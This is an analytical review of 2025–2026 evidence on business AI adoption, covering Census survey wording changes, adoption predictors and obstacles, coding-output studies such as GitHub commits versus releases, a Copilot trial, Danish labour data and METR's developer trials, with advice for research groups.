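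Coding, the task on which many research groups could gain most, was much rarer. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 13% of firms using generative AI use it for coding. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the NC Department of Commerce's analysis of the same supplement, gives 34% in the information sector and 24% in professional and technical services.

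The supplement also asked adopters whether AI had supplemented an employee's work, taken over a task, replaced existing software or introduced a new task. Nationally, 51.5% chose "none of the above", so about half of the firms counted as users reported none of these effects. Only about a tenth of adopters said AI had taken over tasks. Tabarrok notes that the share of this group reporting that it had taken over a "large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

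### Employees who use AI when their firm does not

In 23% of firms, employees used AI for their work, five percentage points more than the share of firms that used it in a business function. Bonney and her colleagues conclude that AI enters firms both from the top down and from the bottom up, because some employees use it without any decision by the firm, and some firms adopt it, for example as a customer-service chatbot, without any employee using it for tasks.

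The five-point gap is a poor measure of unofficial use. The question about the firm covered the past two weeks, while the question about employees covered the past six months, so an employee who tried ChatGPT once in the autumn counts in the second figure but may not count in the first. This difference makes the measured gap too large. A manager filling in the form also does not know everything the staff do, and the resulting under-reporting would make the measured gap too small.

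Unofficial use helps consultants and embedded engineers, because they can start with the staff who already use AI on their own. It also explains why a leader's account of an organisation's uptake can differ from what a visiting engineer finds in the first week.

### The latest reading, and a new name for AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Census figure for American businesses using AI had reached 25.0% by the end of 2026, with 28.2% expecting to use it within six months. Use exceeded 60% among computing and publishing firms, while growth had slowed among firms with fewer than ten employees.

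The rise from 19.8% in May is probably real, but the Bureau changed its question again on 19 October. After an executive order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", the Bureau began asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison reproduces both versions, which show that the examples also changed from technical ones such as machine learning and natural language processing to everyday ones such as marketing, coding and forecasting.

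The new examples may remind some managers of a tool they had forgotten, and the new name may confuse others. After the change, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). That share had risen, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

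Reported AI use jumped after an earlier change in the Bureau's wording, and almost all of the jump came from the new question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", so a restaurant that wrote its menus and advertisements with ChatGPT could fairly answer no. The Bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions". Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group think tank, points out that the reported rate rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it rose from about 12% in September to about 30% by February.

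The same thing happens in Europe. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used an EU survey that asks about both production and other purposes, and found that five times as many firms use AI for some business purpose as for production. The paper's own survey found that 43% of American workers and 32% of European workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026.

Executives report the highest rates of AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted with the central banks of the first three countries. It found that 69% of the firms used AI. *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (Tsipursky, 2026) gives the American share as 78%.

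| American survey question | Period | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Census: firm used AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| Census: firm used AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Census: the same, with firms counted in proportion to staff | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Bick and colleagues: worker uses generative AI for the job | January to February 2026 | 43% |
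| Yotzov and colleagues: executive's firm uses at least one AI technology | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |

All five figures describe the United States within about five months. They differ in who answered, what counted as AI and how much weight large firms received. An executive may count as AI both image generators and machine learning that the accounts department has used for years. The typical American employer is tiny, so a survey that reaches many large firms will find more adopters. Each figure is reasonable for the question its survey asked, but the gap between 18% and 78% reflects differences between the surveys and is not evidence of rapid growth or of failure.

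A research organisation that wants to know its own uptake should therefore ask staff which tasks they used AI for last week, how long they spent and whether they kept the result, rather than whether they use AI. This would take little longer, and a consultant or embedded engineer could use the answers to decide where to begin.

### How heavily people use the tools

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once a quarter and someone who works with an agent all day can both count as users, so it helps to know how long people use the tools. In the four-country survey, more than two-thirds of the executives used AI in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. If an executive did in those 1.5 hours what used to take three, the uplift over a 40-hour week would be less than 1.04, a small fraction of the gains that the economic models allow for office work. However, executives spend much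 of their week in meetings, so the most they could gain from AI may be small.

Usage records don't depend on people's memory, as survey answers do. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied the records of organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that an employer buys and administers centrally. They measured use partly in output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates. The total rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had signed up by June 2025. For every 100 tokens generated in June 2025, customers generated 700 in March 2026, about 400 of them in organisations that were already customers. Existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the growth, and new ones for the rest.

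That growth is much faster than the Census figures show, which suggests that counting adopters misses much of the change. A firm that adopted AI in 2024 and then quadrupled its use in nine months still counts as one adopter in the Census data. But the amount of generated text is a crude measure of benefit, because it also rises when a new model writes longer answers to the same questions.

During the period, almost all the text came from ordinary ChatGPT and very little from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they are the main way today's models can do a day's work at a time. So as late as March 2026, some of the most willing corporate customers were still mostly chatting with a chatbot. For organisations that do a lot of coding, the share of text that comes from agents is probably a better sign than any adoption rate of how far they are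 from making full use of AI.

Chatterji and colleagues also found that, six months after adoption, use in 1,764 organisations had spread across job functions and levels of seniority, but early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives. Junior staff may simply do more of the writing and analysis that AI helps with. If research groups follow the same pattern, doctoral students know best what the tool can do, and the person who could reorganise the group's work around it knows least. The records don't show whether this is true of research groups.

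The data also come from only one product, and exclude staff who use personal accounts or an employer's subscription to a rival. Among public companies, Chatterji and colleagues remove known customers for other OpenAI products, then treat any remaining firm without a matching ChatGPT Enterprise account as a non-adopter, even if it has standardised on Claude. The analysis of workers covers only organisations that were still active customers after six months, and job titles are missing for many users. Chatterji and two co-authors work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors. They report only aggregate results, and for commercial reasons drew a random sample of the public companies instead of using all of them. The growth figures may still be right, but other researchers cannot check them.

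### Most firms report no effect

In the four-country survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment. As a group, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, while American executives expected 2.25%.

Executives who answer "no effect" in such a survey may have missed a small one. Sales per employee change by several per cent a year for reasons unrelated to software, so an executive could hardly detect a 1% gain. If staff use the time they save to work more carefully, sales do not change at all. The answers are therefore good evidence that most firms have not had large gains, but small gains could easily go unreported.

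They also bear on the productivity J-curve. If many firms were in the dip, some executives should have noticed lower output, but most noticed no change in either direction. The Census supplement, as reported by Tabarrok, may explain this. It found that 64% of American adopters had changed nothing about the business to use AI. Another 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. A firm that makes no complementary investment has no dip to get through, but it has little reason to expect the later rise. "Give it time" is therefore poor advice for the 64%, though it is sound advice for a firm that has spent a year rebuilding its workflows.

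A firm that uses AI to polish its advertisements may be right to change nothing, since that use needs no new workflow. Bonney and her colleagues found, however, that firms with better commercial performance used AI in more functions and tasks and had invested more in it. A single survey supplement cannot show whether the investment helped these firms or they had more money to invest. Studies that follow output over time are better suited to this question.

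### Which firms adopt

Studies of what separates AI adopters from other firms repeatedly find that management is a factor. The most careful evidence on whether good management comes before adoption is from Britain. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a government survey that scores firms on structured management practices, such as setting targets, tracking performance and reviewing processes. Firms with higher scores in 2020 were significantly more likely to have adopted AI by 2023. Since the scores came first, AI cannot have caused them.

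Practices for monitoring performance, such as tracking key indicators against targets, best predicted AI adoption. Practices for continuous improvement and for managing employees predicted it weakly or not at all. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites develop products were also more likely to adopt AI. Coyle and colleagues suggest that people close to the work are better placed to see where AI would help.

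Well-run firms might adopt AI simply because they do everything well, or because they are richer, more ambitious or in the right business. To address this, Coyle and colleagues compared adopters with similar non-adopters. They also found that the same scores did not predict the adoption of robots, specialised equipment or specialised software. This is good evidence against the idea that well-run firms buy every technology, but weaker evidence against the idea that they buy new ones, since robots were an old technology by 2023. Coyle and colleagues allow that AI's novelty may explain part of the result.

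Their data also show that firms using AI spent six times as much as others on advertising and marketing services in 2021, and four times as much on software and databases. Adopters were thus already unusual before ChatGPT existed. Another possibility is that a firm that measures everything knows whether it uses AI, while the person who answers the survey for a badly run firm may not know that it does.

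The sample limits how far the findings apply to research. The survey leaves out the public sector, financial firms and businesses with fewer than ten employees, and the main analysis covers 1,292 firms. A university department that is relaxed about targets may not need a dashboard to benefit from a coding agent. But the likely mechanism would still apply, namely that an organisation which already records what it does has data an AI system can use and can tell whether the system helped.

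Bick and colleagues studied AI use among workers and found that people whose firms had better personnel management used AI more, after allowing for country, demographics and type of firm. Workers whose employer encouraged them to use AI, or gave them tools, were much more likely to use it. Training did not predict use. Differences in workers' occupations, industries, firm sizes and demographics account for 55% of the average gap in AI use between the United States and the European countries. Together with differences in employer encouragement, they account for nearly all of it.

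A short course looked like the best first step for the research group where only half of the staff used the tool. Bick and colleagues' result suggests that the course may achieve little unless the head of the group also says plainly that people should use AI and pays for the accounts. Training may still affect how well people use the tools, but Bick and colleagues' question on use does not measure that.

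These figures also do not prove that encouragement causes use. The same worker reported both, and someone who uses AI every day is more likely to remember the chief executive's email recommending it. Managers may also encourage AI where the work already suits it. A field experiment that varied encouragement at random would show whether it increases use. Randomised studies of management advice in general are relevant to whether outsiders can improve the practices that Coyle and colleagues found to matter.

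The predictors of adoption also differ by type of AI. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked Danish surveys from 2023 and 2024 to government registers of every firm's workforce. The study separated generative AI from "core AI", which includes machine learning and image recognition. Core AI usually needs a firm's own data and specialists to set it up, while anyone with a browser can start using generative AI. Firms with many science and engineering graduates were more likely to adopt core AI, and firms with many other university graduates were more likely to adopt generative AI. Larger firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt either type.

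The share of graduates in a firm's workforce mainly predicted whether it adopted AI at all. Among adopters, education mattered much less, and size and digital maturity predicted how widely a firm deployed the technology. If this holds for research groups, a laboratory full of clever people would try AI early but get no further than scattered uses, because its data and systems could not support more. The laboratory with scripts on twelve laptops fits this pattern quite well. An engineer can fix this sort of problem, but a visiting adviser cannot change who works there.

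The Danish result needs some caution. Only about a fifth of the firms that Statistics Denmark approached responded, although Pulito and colleagues could use the registers to correct for many of the differences between these firms and the rest. They measured the workforce in 2022, before adoption, but measured digital maturity in the same survey as adoption, so the result may partly reflect firms that tidied up their systems because they wanted AI.

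### The obstacles firms name

The Census supplement asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months, which made up 56% of American businesses, why not, and let them choose several reasons. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* and a summary, both from the NC Department of Commerce, give the answers for North Carolina, whose results on the other questions closely follow the national ones.

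| Reason given | Share | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | Nobody, if the firm has no suitable work; otherwise an outsider who can demonstrate a use |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | An outside helper |
| Privacy or security | 22% | The firm's leaders, with technical help |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | Developers of better models and products |
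| Too expensive | 7% | Leaders who set budgets; falling prices |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | An outside helper, or the firm by hiring |

Knowledge and skills are what an outsider could most plainly supply. Firms could choose more than one answer, so somewhere between 22% and 28% of these firms said they lacked at least one of the two. Many of them probably also chose "not applicable". If so, learning more about AI might only confirm that they have little use for it. Only 13% blamed the technology itself, which seems to count against Patel's view that AI's missing abilities explain the delay, but a manager who has found that AI cannot do the firm's work may well tick "not applicable" instead.

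Price is low on the list because these firms have not yet tried to integrate AI. A firm that pictures a monthly subscription will not mention the weeks of staff time needed to connect its data. The question went only to firms with no plans to adopt AI, so the table omits the firms most relevant to delay, such as one that uses AI in two functions but can't get it to work in a third.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was lower in industries where more firms complained of missing data, missing expertise, incompatible systems or a lack of useful applications. This link grew stronger over the period, while the links with cost and with legal, ethical and privacy worries weakened. If the trend holds, more of the remaining obstacles will be ones an engineer could work on.

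However, Cette and colleagues acknowledge that firms may complain more about data and expertise because they have begun to use AI and run into these problems. The researchers also found lower adoption where regulation restricts competition among an industry's suppliers, and where strict hiring and firing rules apply to industries with high staff turnover. Consultants cannot remove these rules for a client, and employees may have good reasons for wanting to keep the job protection.

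Some stated obstacles may also be excuses. Respondents may choose "privacy" because it sounds more respectable than "I have not looked into it", or "not applicable" because it is the quickest way to finish a nine-minute form. The Census figures give a rough check, because firms facing an immovable obstacle would not adopt AI soon afterwards. Lichtenberg reports that actual use in late 2026 was 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Presumably some firms that had expected not to use AI, or had been unsure, adopted it, though the change of wording in October may account for part of the difference.

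Firms are not much better at explaining why they adopt AI than why they don't. A 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as described by the trade news site TechInformed, found that early adopters' stated reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

A group can test whether an obstacle is real by removing it for one project. If a laboratory blames confidentiality, it can give a few members an approved tool and a published dataset for a month. If they use the tool heavily, the rule on confidential data is limiting the laboratory's use of AI, and the head of the group has a reason to ask for a secure system. If they still use it only for minor tasks such as shortening emails, something other than the rule was stopping them.

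## Output data and experiments: what happens to the time saved

Most executives in the four-country survey saw no effect of AI on their firm's sales per employee. But AI can save time without raising sales. A person may do a task faster without finishing more work, a team may finish more work than anyone has time to check, and a firm may find no buyers for the extra work. Records of people's output show where the gains stop. These records are most detailed for programming, because programmers' tools log almost every step.

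### From lines of code to released software

Programmers who work together usually keep their code on a site such as GitHub. A programmer saves each set of related changes as a "commit" and groups commits into a "pull request" for colleagues to check and merge into the project. The team periodically packages the project as a "release" that users can install.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these steps. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; supervised agents, which write and run code while the developer watches; and background agents, which work alone and hand back a finished pull request. They compared each new user with a developer who was about as active in the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025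 may have used it privately. The table shows how much more developers produced 21 to 30 weeks after adopting a tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, come from adding up the effects of successive tools. The commit figure includes 34 percentage points from background agents, but the release figure includes nothing from them because Demirer, Musolff and Yang could not isolate an agent's contribution to a release. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap a little. Without background agents, commits rose by 145%, still about five times as much as releases.

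Their explanation is a chain of weak links. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as checking, deciding and coordinating. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and human effort, and θ is roughly the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang fitted both to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. The best fit was σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75.

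With these values, no stage can pass on more than a 1.59-fold gain, however much the stage before it produces. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, gives 9% more releases for autocomplete, close to the measured 10%. The formula also gives about 9% for unlimited code, so a better autocomplete would have led to almost no further releases. Kwa's estimate that σ is at least 0.5 came from merged code at Anthropic, and merging is only the middle of this chain.

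Like Jones and Tonetti's calculation, the formula assumes that nobody moves to other work, so its estimate is low. Agents increased releases by 20%, while the formula predicts 9%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to agents helping with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. A modest tool near the end of the chain can therefore increase output more than a powerful one at the start. For example, a laboratory might finish more papers with a tool that finds errors in analyses than with one that writes the scripts faster.

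Developers chose when to adopt, and people often try a new tool just as they start a busy period. To see how much this matters, Demirer, Musolff and Yang ran the same comparison for two tools that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, was associated with a 23% rise. Busy periods therefore cannot explain a rise as large as 109%. The release figures are less certain, because they cover only the minority of developers who had published releases before. Releases rose 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code, but almost not at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's supervised agent.

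### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on commercial AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026.

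This result is compatible with the small rise in releases on GitHub. Pull requests are in the middle of the chain, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found a large gain, about 2.5-fold with all three generations of tools. He and colleagues did not count releases or sales, so their data do not show whether customers received twice as much.

AI probably caused much of the doubling, but not necessarily all of it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI with that of co-workers in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and was about 1.5 times as high at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once. It might have come from better models, shared AI tools or something unrelated, so AI's effect lies between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold.

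The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet such a target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Developers were active on one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that the extra pull requests were padding, although they do not show how useful the added code was.

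After allowing for each developer's own use of AI, output was only slightly higher after the June 2025 order than before it, by at most about 10%. But the order may still explain much of the result, because it led most developers to start using Claude Code and was part of a push in which the company changed how it reviewed code. The company could send pull requests to AI reviewers, whereas a developer who buys an agent to work on a public project cannot change who checks the code. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Because this change reached every developer at once, the comparison between colleagues cannot measure its effect.

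The proportion of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. This is reassuring but weak evidence of quality, because developers reverse a change only when someone notices a fault soon and thinks it serious enough to undo the whole change instead of patching it. Code that is hard to maintain causes trouble later and seldom leads to a reversal. He and colleagues therefore treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

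Ordering people to raise a particular measure also changes how they treat it. Reviewers knew that the company was counting merged pull requests, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half, while the total number of pull requests grew much larger. Reviewers may have trusted the code more or had no time to read it. A research director who ordered staff to double the number of analyses would have the same difficulty interpreting the result.

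Developers at this company had the same tools but gained very different amounts. The heaviest quarter of users reached about three times their earlier output within nine months, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. If heavy use caused the gain, light users could still have achieved most of their potential gain without a new model. But productive people may also use AI more because they have more work in progress, so He et al. call the pattern descriptive.

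He and colleagues found that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases, which seems to count against Patel's view that gains depend on better models. However, only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and if a better model also improved the AI reviewers, it would have helped non-users too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that commits by the earliest adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, but that rise covers only about a month of data. Neither result shows whether developers gained more from practice or from better models.

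The gain was also much larger in newer code. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which date back as far as 2012. Some of the difference may be a task limit, if models know old programming frameworks less well. Some may be organisational, if nobody wrote down why the old code works as it does, and an engineer could help to fix that.

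### Review, testing and demand

Writing code takes up only 25–35% of the work of developing software, according to the blogger Dubach. Under Amdahl's law, writing code instantly would raise output by only 33–54%. Most of the work is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing. Faster coding is also useful only if users want the result.

The evidence is best for the review stage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. They did not go through more rounds of correction, which suggests that they waited longer for reviewers' attention and were not simply of lower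 quality.

AI can do some of the reviewing, but developers doubt that this has solved the problem. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review made reviewing better and faster, but those who used it had as much difficulty keeping up as those who did not. The most overloaded teams may be the ones that turn to AI review, so this does not show that it is useless. Some firms have removed human review, including the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that no human may review their code.

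Testing is harder to isolate in the GitHub data because it falls mostly between the pull request, where supervised agents brought a 65% gain, and the release, where they brought 20%, along with reviewing and the decision to publish. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, a practitioner's blog post, cites a report by CircleCI, which found that developers were writing code faster while less of it reached users and systems became less stable. Bowley thinks that only teams with thorough automated tests benefit. This is plausible, because an automated test can check ten times as much code with little extra work, while a person who tries out each new feature by hand cannot. However, CircleCI sells automated testing, so its report deserves some caution.

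Demand limits the value of software even after its release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received 30,000–50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and the number of new apps on Google Play began to rise after a long decline. Growth did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

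The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no time to find and try them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The figures also omit software that companies write for their own use. A laboratory's analysis script is software of this kind and has a user from the start, so a research group is less at risk from weak demand for its tools than an app developer is, though it still needs people to read its papers.

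The three limits need different kinds of help. An engineer can set up automated tests, and a group's leaders can give people time and credit for reviewing. Neither can create demand for work that nobody wants, so a group should consider which results people are waiting for when choosing what to speed up.

### Less time on email, the same time in meetings

Records of office work show a similar loss between the individual and the group. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. For six months, half of the workers had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. The software logged the workers' activity, so the results do not depend on self-reports.

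Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, and access to the assistant cut this by 1.3 hours. The cut was 3.6 hours, or 31%, for workers who became regular users because they were given access, where regular use means using the assistant in at least half of the weeks. They answered about as many email conversations as before and, if anything, slightly faster. They also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email. About a quarter of the time saved on email came from outside working hours, so some of the benefit went to workers and not to their employers.

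Time in meetings did not change, although workers used the assistant more there than anywhere else. The assistant could transcribe the discussion, list follow-up tasks and tell a latecomer what had happened in the last ten minutes. People with the assistant were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, but they did not attend fewer or shorter meetings. They also did not complete more documents, although regular users finished documents with several authors about 25% faster.

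Dillon and colleagues attribute the difference to who has to agree to a change. A worker can decide alone to skim a summary instead of reading 40 messages, but everyone who attends a weekly meeting has to agree to shorten it or replace it with an AI summary. During the trial, the median worker had only one close colleague who also had the assistant, so few workers were in a good position to propose such a change.

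This makes the trial unusually useful for separating individual from organisational lag. The same people had the same tool over the same months, so differences in skill, enthusiasm or model quality cannot easily explain why email changed and meetings did not. The effect on email, which people could change alone, appeared in the first month and persisted, whereas meetings, which needed coordination, had not changed after six months. If slow learning had been the main obstacle, the effect on email should have grown gradually.

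Another possible explanation is that the assistant is good at email but poor at replacing what people do in meetings, such as negotiating or building trust. In that case, the assistant's limits, not the organisation, kept meetings the same length. Or the assistant may make meetings more useful, so that people move more work into them, as a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests. Dillon and colleagues found little sign that people had changed the kinds of meetings they attended. They also found no significant difference between workers with more and with fewer colleagues who had the assistant, but even in the half with more, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. A trial that gave the assistant to whole teams, and asked some of them to redesign their meetings, would test the organisational explanation directly.

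Use also varied widely between firms. At one firm, workers with access used the assistant in 6% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. A person's firm predicted their use more than twice as well as their earlier pattern of email, meetings and writing did. Differences between industries explained little. Training or management might account for the gap between firms, but Dillon and colleagues could not observe either.

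Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms, and the workers used early versions of the tool. But the trial measured what people did, and a seller would be unlikely to want the null result on meetings. A laboratory that only buys subscriptions should expect something similar. Members will probably write emails and scripts faster, and the weekly group meeting will take as long as before unless the head of the group changes it.

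### Hours and pay in Denmark

People who save time might work fewer hours or earn more, and Danish records make it possible to look for both across a country. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbots to official data on hours and earnings. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations whose work suits chatbots, in late 2023 and again in 2024. They compared how hours and pay changed for users and non-users, and used differences in employers' policies as variation that workers had not chosen.

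Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect in any occupation, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. Workers reported that chatbots saved them 3% of their time on average, a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. The March 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reaches the same result with a somewhat wider bound, ruling out effects above 2% two years after chatbots arrived. The estimates therefore describe roughly the end of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

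The lack of an effect holds even for intensive users, early adopters, workers who reported large gains and workplaces that had invested substantially, according to a revised abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. It also holds in occupations with flexible pay, so rigid wage agreements cannot be the whole explanation.

The Danish findings rule out that many workers took the saved time off or that employers raised pay because of it, but they leave open whether employers received more or better work. Someone who saves an hour and uses it to write a better report works the same hours for the same pay. Most researchers are in this position because their contracts fix their hours and pay.

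Employers added tasks such as checking AI output, generating content and connecting AI to other systems, according to the University of Chicago business school's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Some of the time saved may therefore have gone into work that exists only because of AI.

### American factories lost productivity first

The best measurements of a J-curve inside firms concern factories and an older kind of AI, industrial AI, such as cameras that learn to spot defective products. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and followed their results until 2022. Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

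Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. McElheran and colleagues combined several questions into an index of AI use. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index, a typical difference between plants, had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, meaning output relative to the labour, equipment and materials used. This comparison could mislead if struggling plants turn to AI, so the researchers also looked at plants that adopted AI because they were not held back by a shortage of AI expertise. They estimated that those plants lost about 44% of their productivity.

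The 44% estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether expertise was available, so it is not a forecast for a typical adopter. It leaves out digitally advanced plants that would have adopted anyway. It also rests on the assumption that AI expertise affects a plant's productivity only through AI. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because several methods gave the same direction.

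McElheran and colleagues found that much of the loss was real, not just the accounting error that the basic J-curve model describes. Half-finished goods piled up between production steps, and plants bought more robots and cut staff. Some of the loss came from ordinary disruption, which leaves no asset behind.

The later gains were smaller and uneven. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. These figures cover only businesses that survived, so they overstate the later gains for adopters as a whole. The surveys also did not record when each plant started using AI, so McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the average adopter broke even.

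Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from giving up management routines that had worked well, such as systematic tracking of production. The British finding was that firms with good monitoring practices adopt AI more often, but adopting it can damage those same practices. Similarly, once AI has written the code, a laboratory group could easily drop the weekly session in which members go through each other's analyses. A helper should find out which routines catch errors before installing a tool.

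Parts of a firm can also gain without using AI themselves. McElheran and colleagues estimated that plants without AI were 40% more productive per worker if they belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere, though this figure has the same weaknesses as the 44%. Likely reasons include shared knowledge and work moving between sites. A trial that compares users with non-users in one organisation would miss this benefit, or even underestimate the gain to users because the non-users had improved too.

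McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play," especially for established firms. This is truer of industrial AI than of chatbots, which need no new machinery and caused little disruption in the Danish and Microsoft studies. A biology laboratory that buys twelve chatbot subscriptions is closer to the Danish offices, and should expect a smaller dip in productivity and a smaller gain than one that builds an automated image-analysis pipeline, which is closer to the factories.

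### Developers who thought they were faster

All of these results depend on good measurement, and people are poor judges of their own speed with AI. METR showed this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), but Dubach notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

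The 19% slowdown is out of date. It comes from experts using early-2025 tools on mature projects, where AI had least to add, and METR thinks AI now speeds such developers up. The gap between belief and measurement still matters, because many claims about AI rest on asking people how much time it saves, including OpenAI's about heavy users and the 3% in Denmark. The trial does not show that people always overestimate, since a developer who hands several tasks to agents at once could just as easily underestimate the time saved.

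People may make this error because they judge speed by effort. Waiting for an agent and correcting its output may feel easier than writing code, even when it takes longer. That would benefit the developer without increasing output. A research group that asks its members whether AI helps them will learn something about their comfort, but it needs a record of finished work to measure their productivity.

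METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that it could not trust the results. Many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

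In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks. Five would take ten hours each by hand and two with AI, and the other five would take four hours each with or without AI. AI would cut the total from 70 hours to 30. If the developer keeps the first five tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no speedup.

In the raw data, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Bowley objects to posts that cited the first figure as a finding that AI now makes developers 18% more productive. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, and in its *Progress Report* (2026) judged that the true speedup was probably larger than the data suggest. Time per task had also become hard to define, because developers worked on other things while an agent ran.

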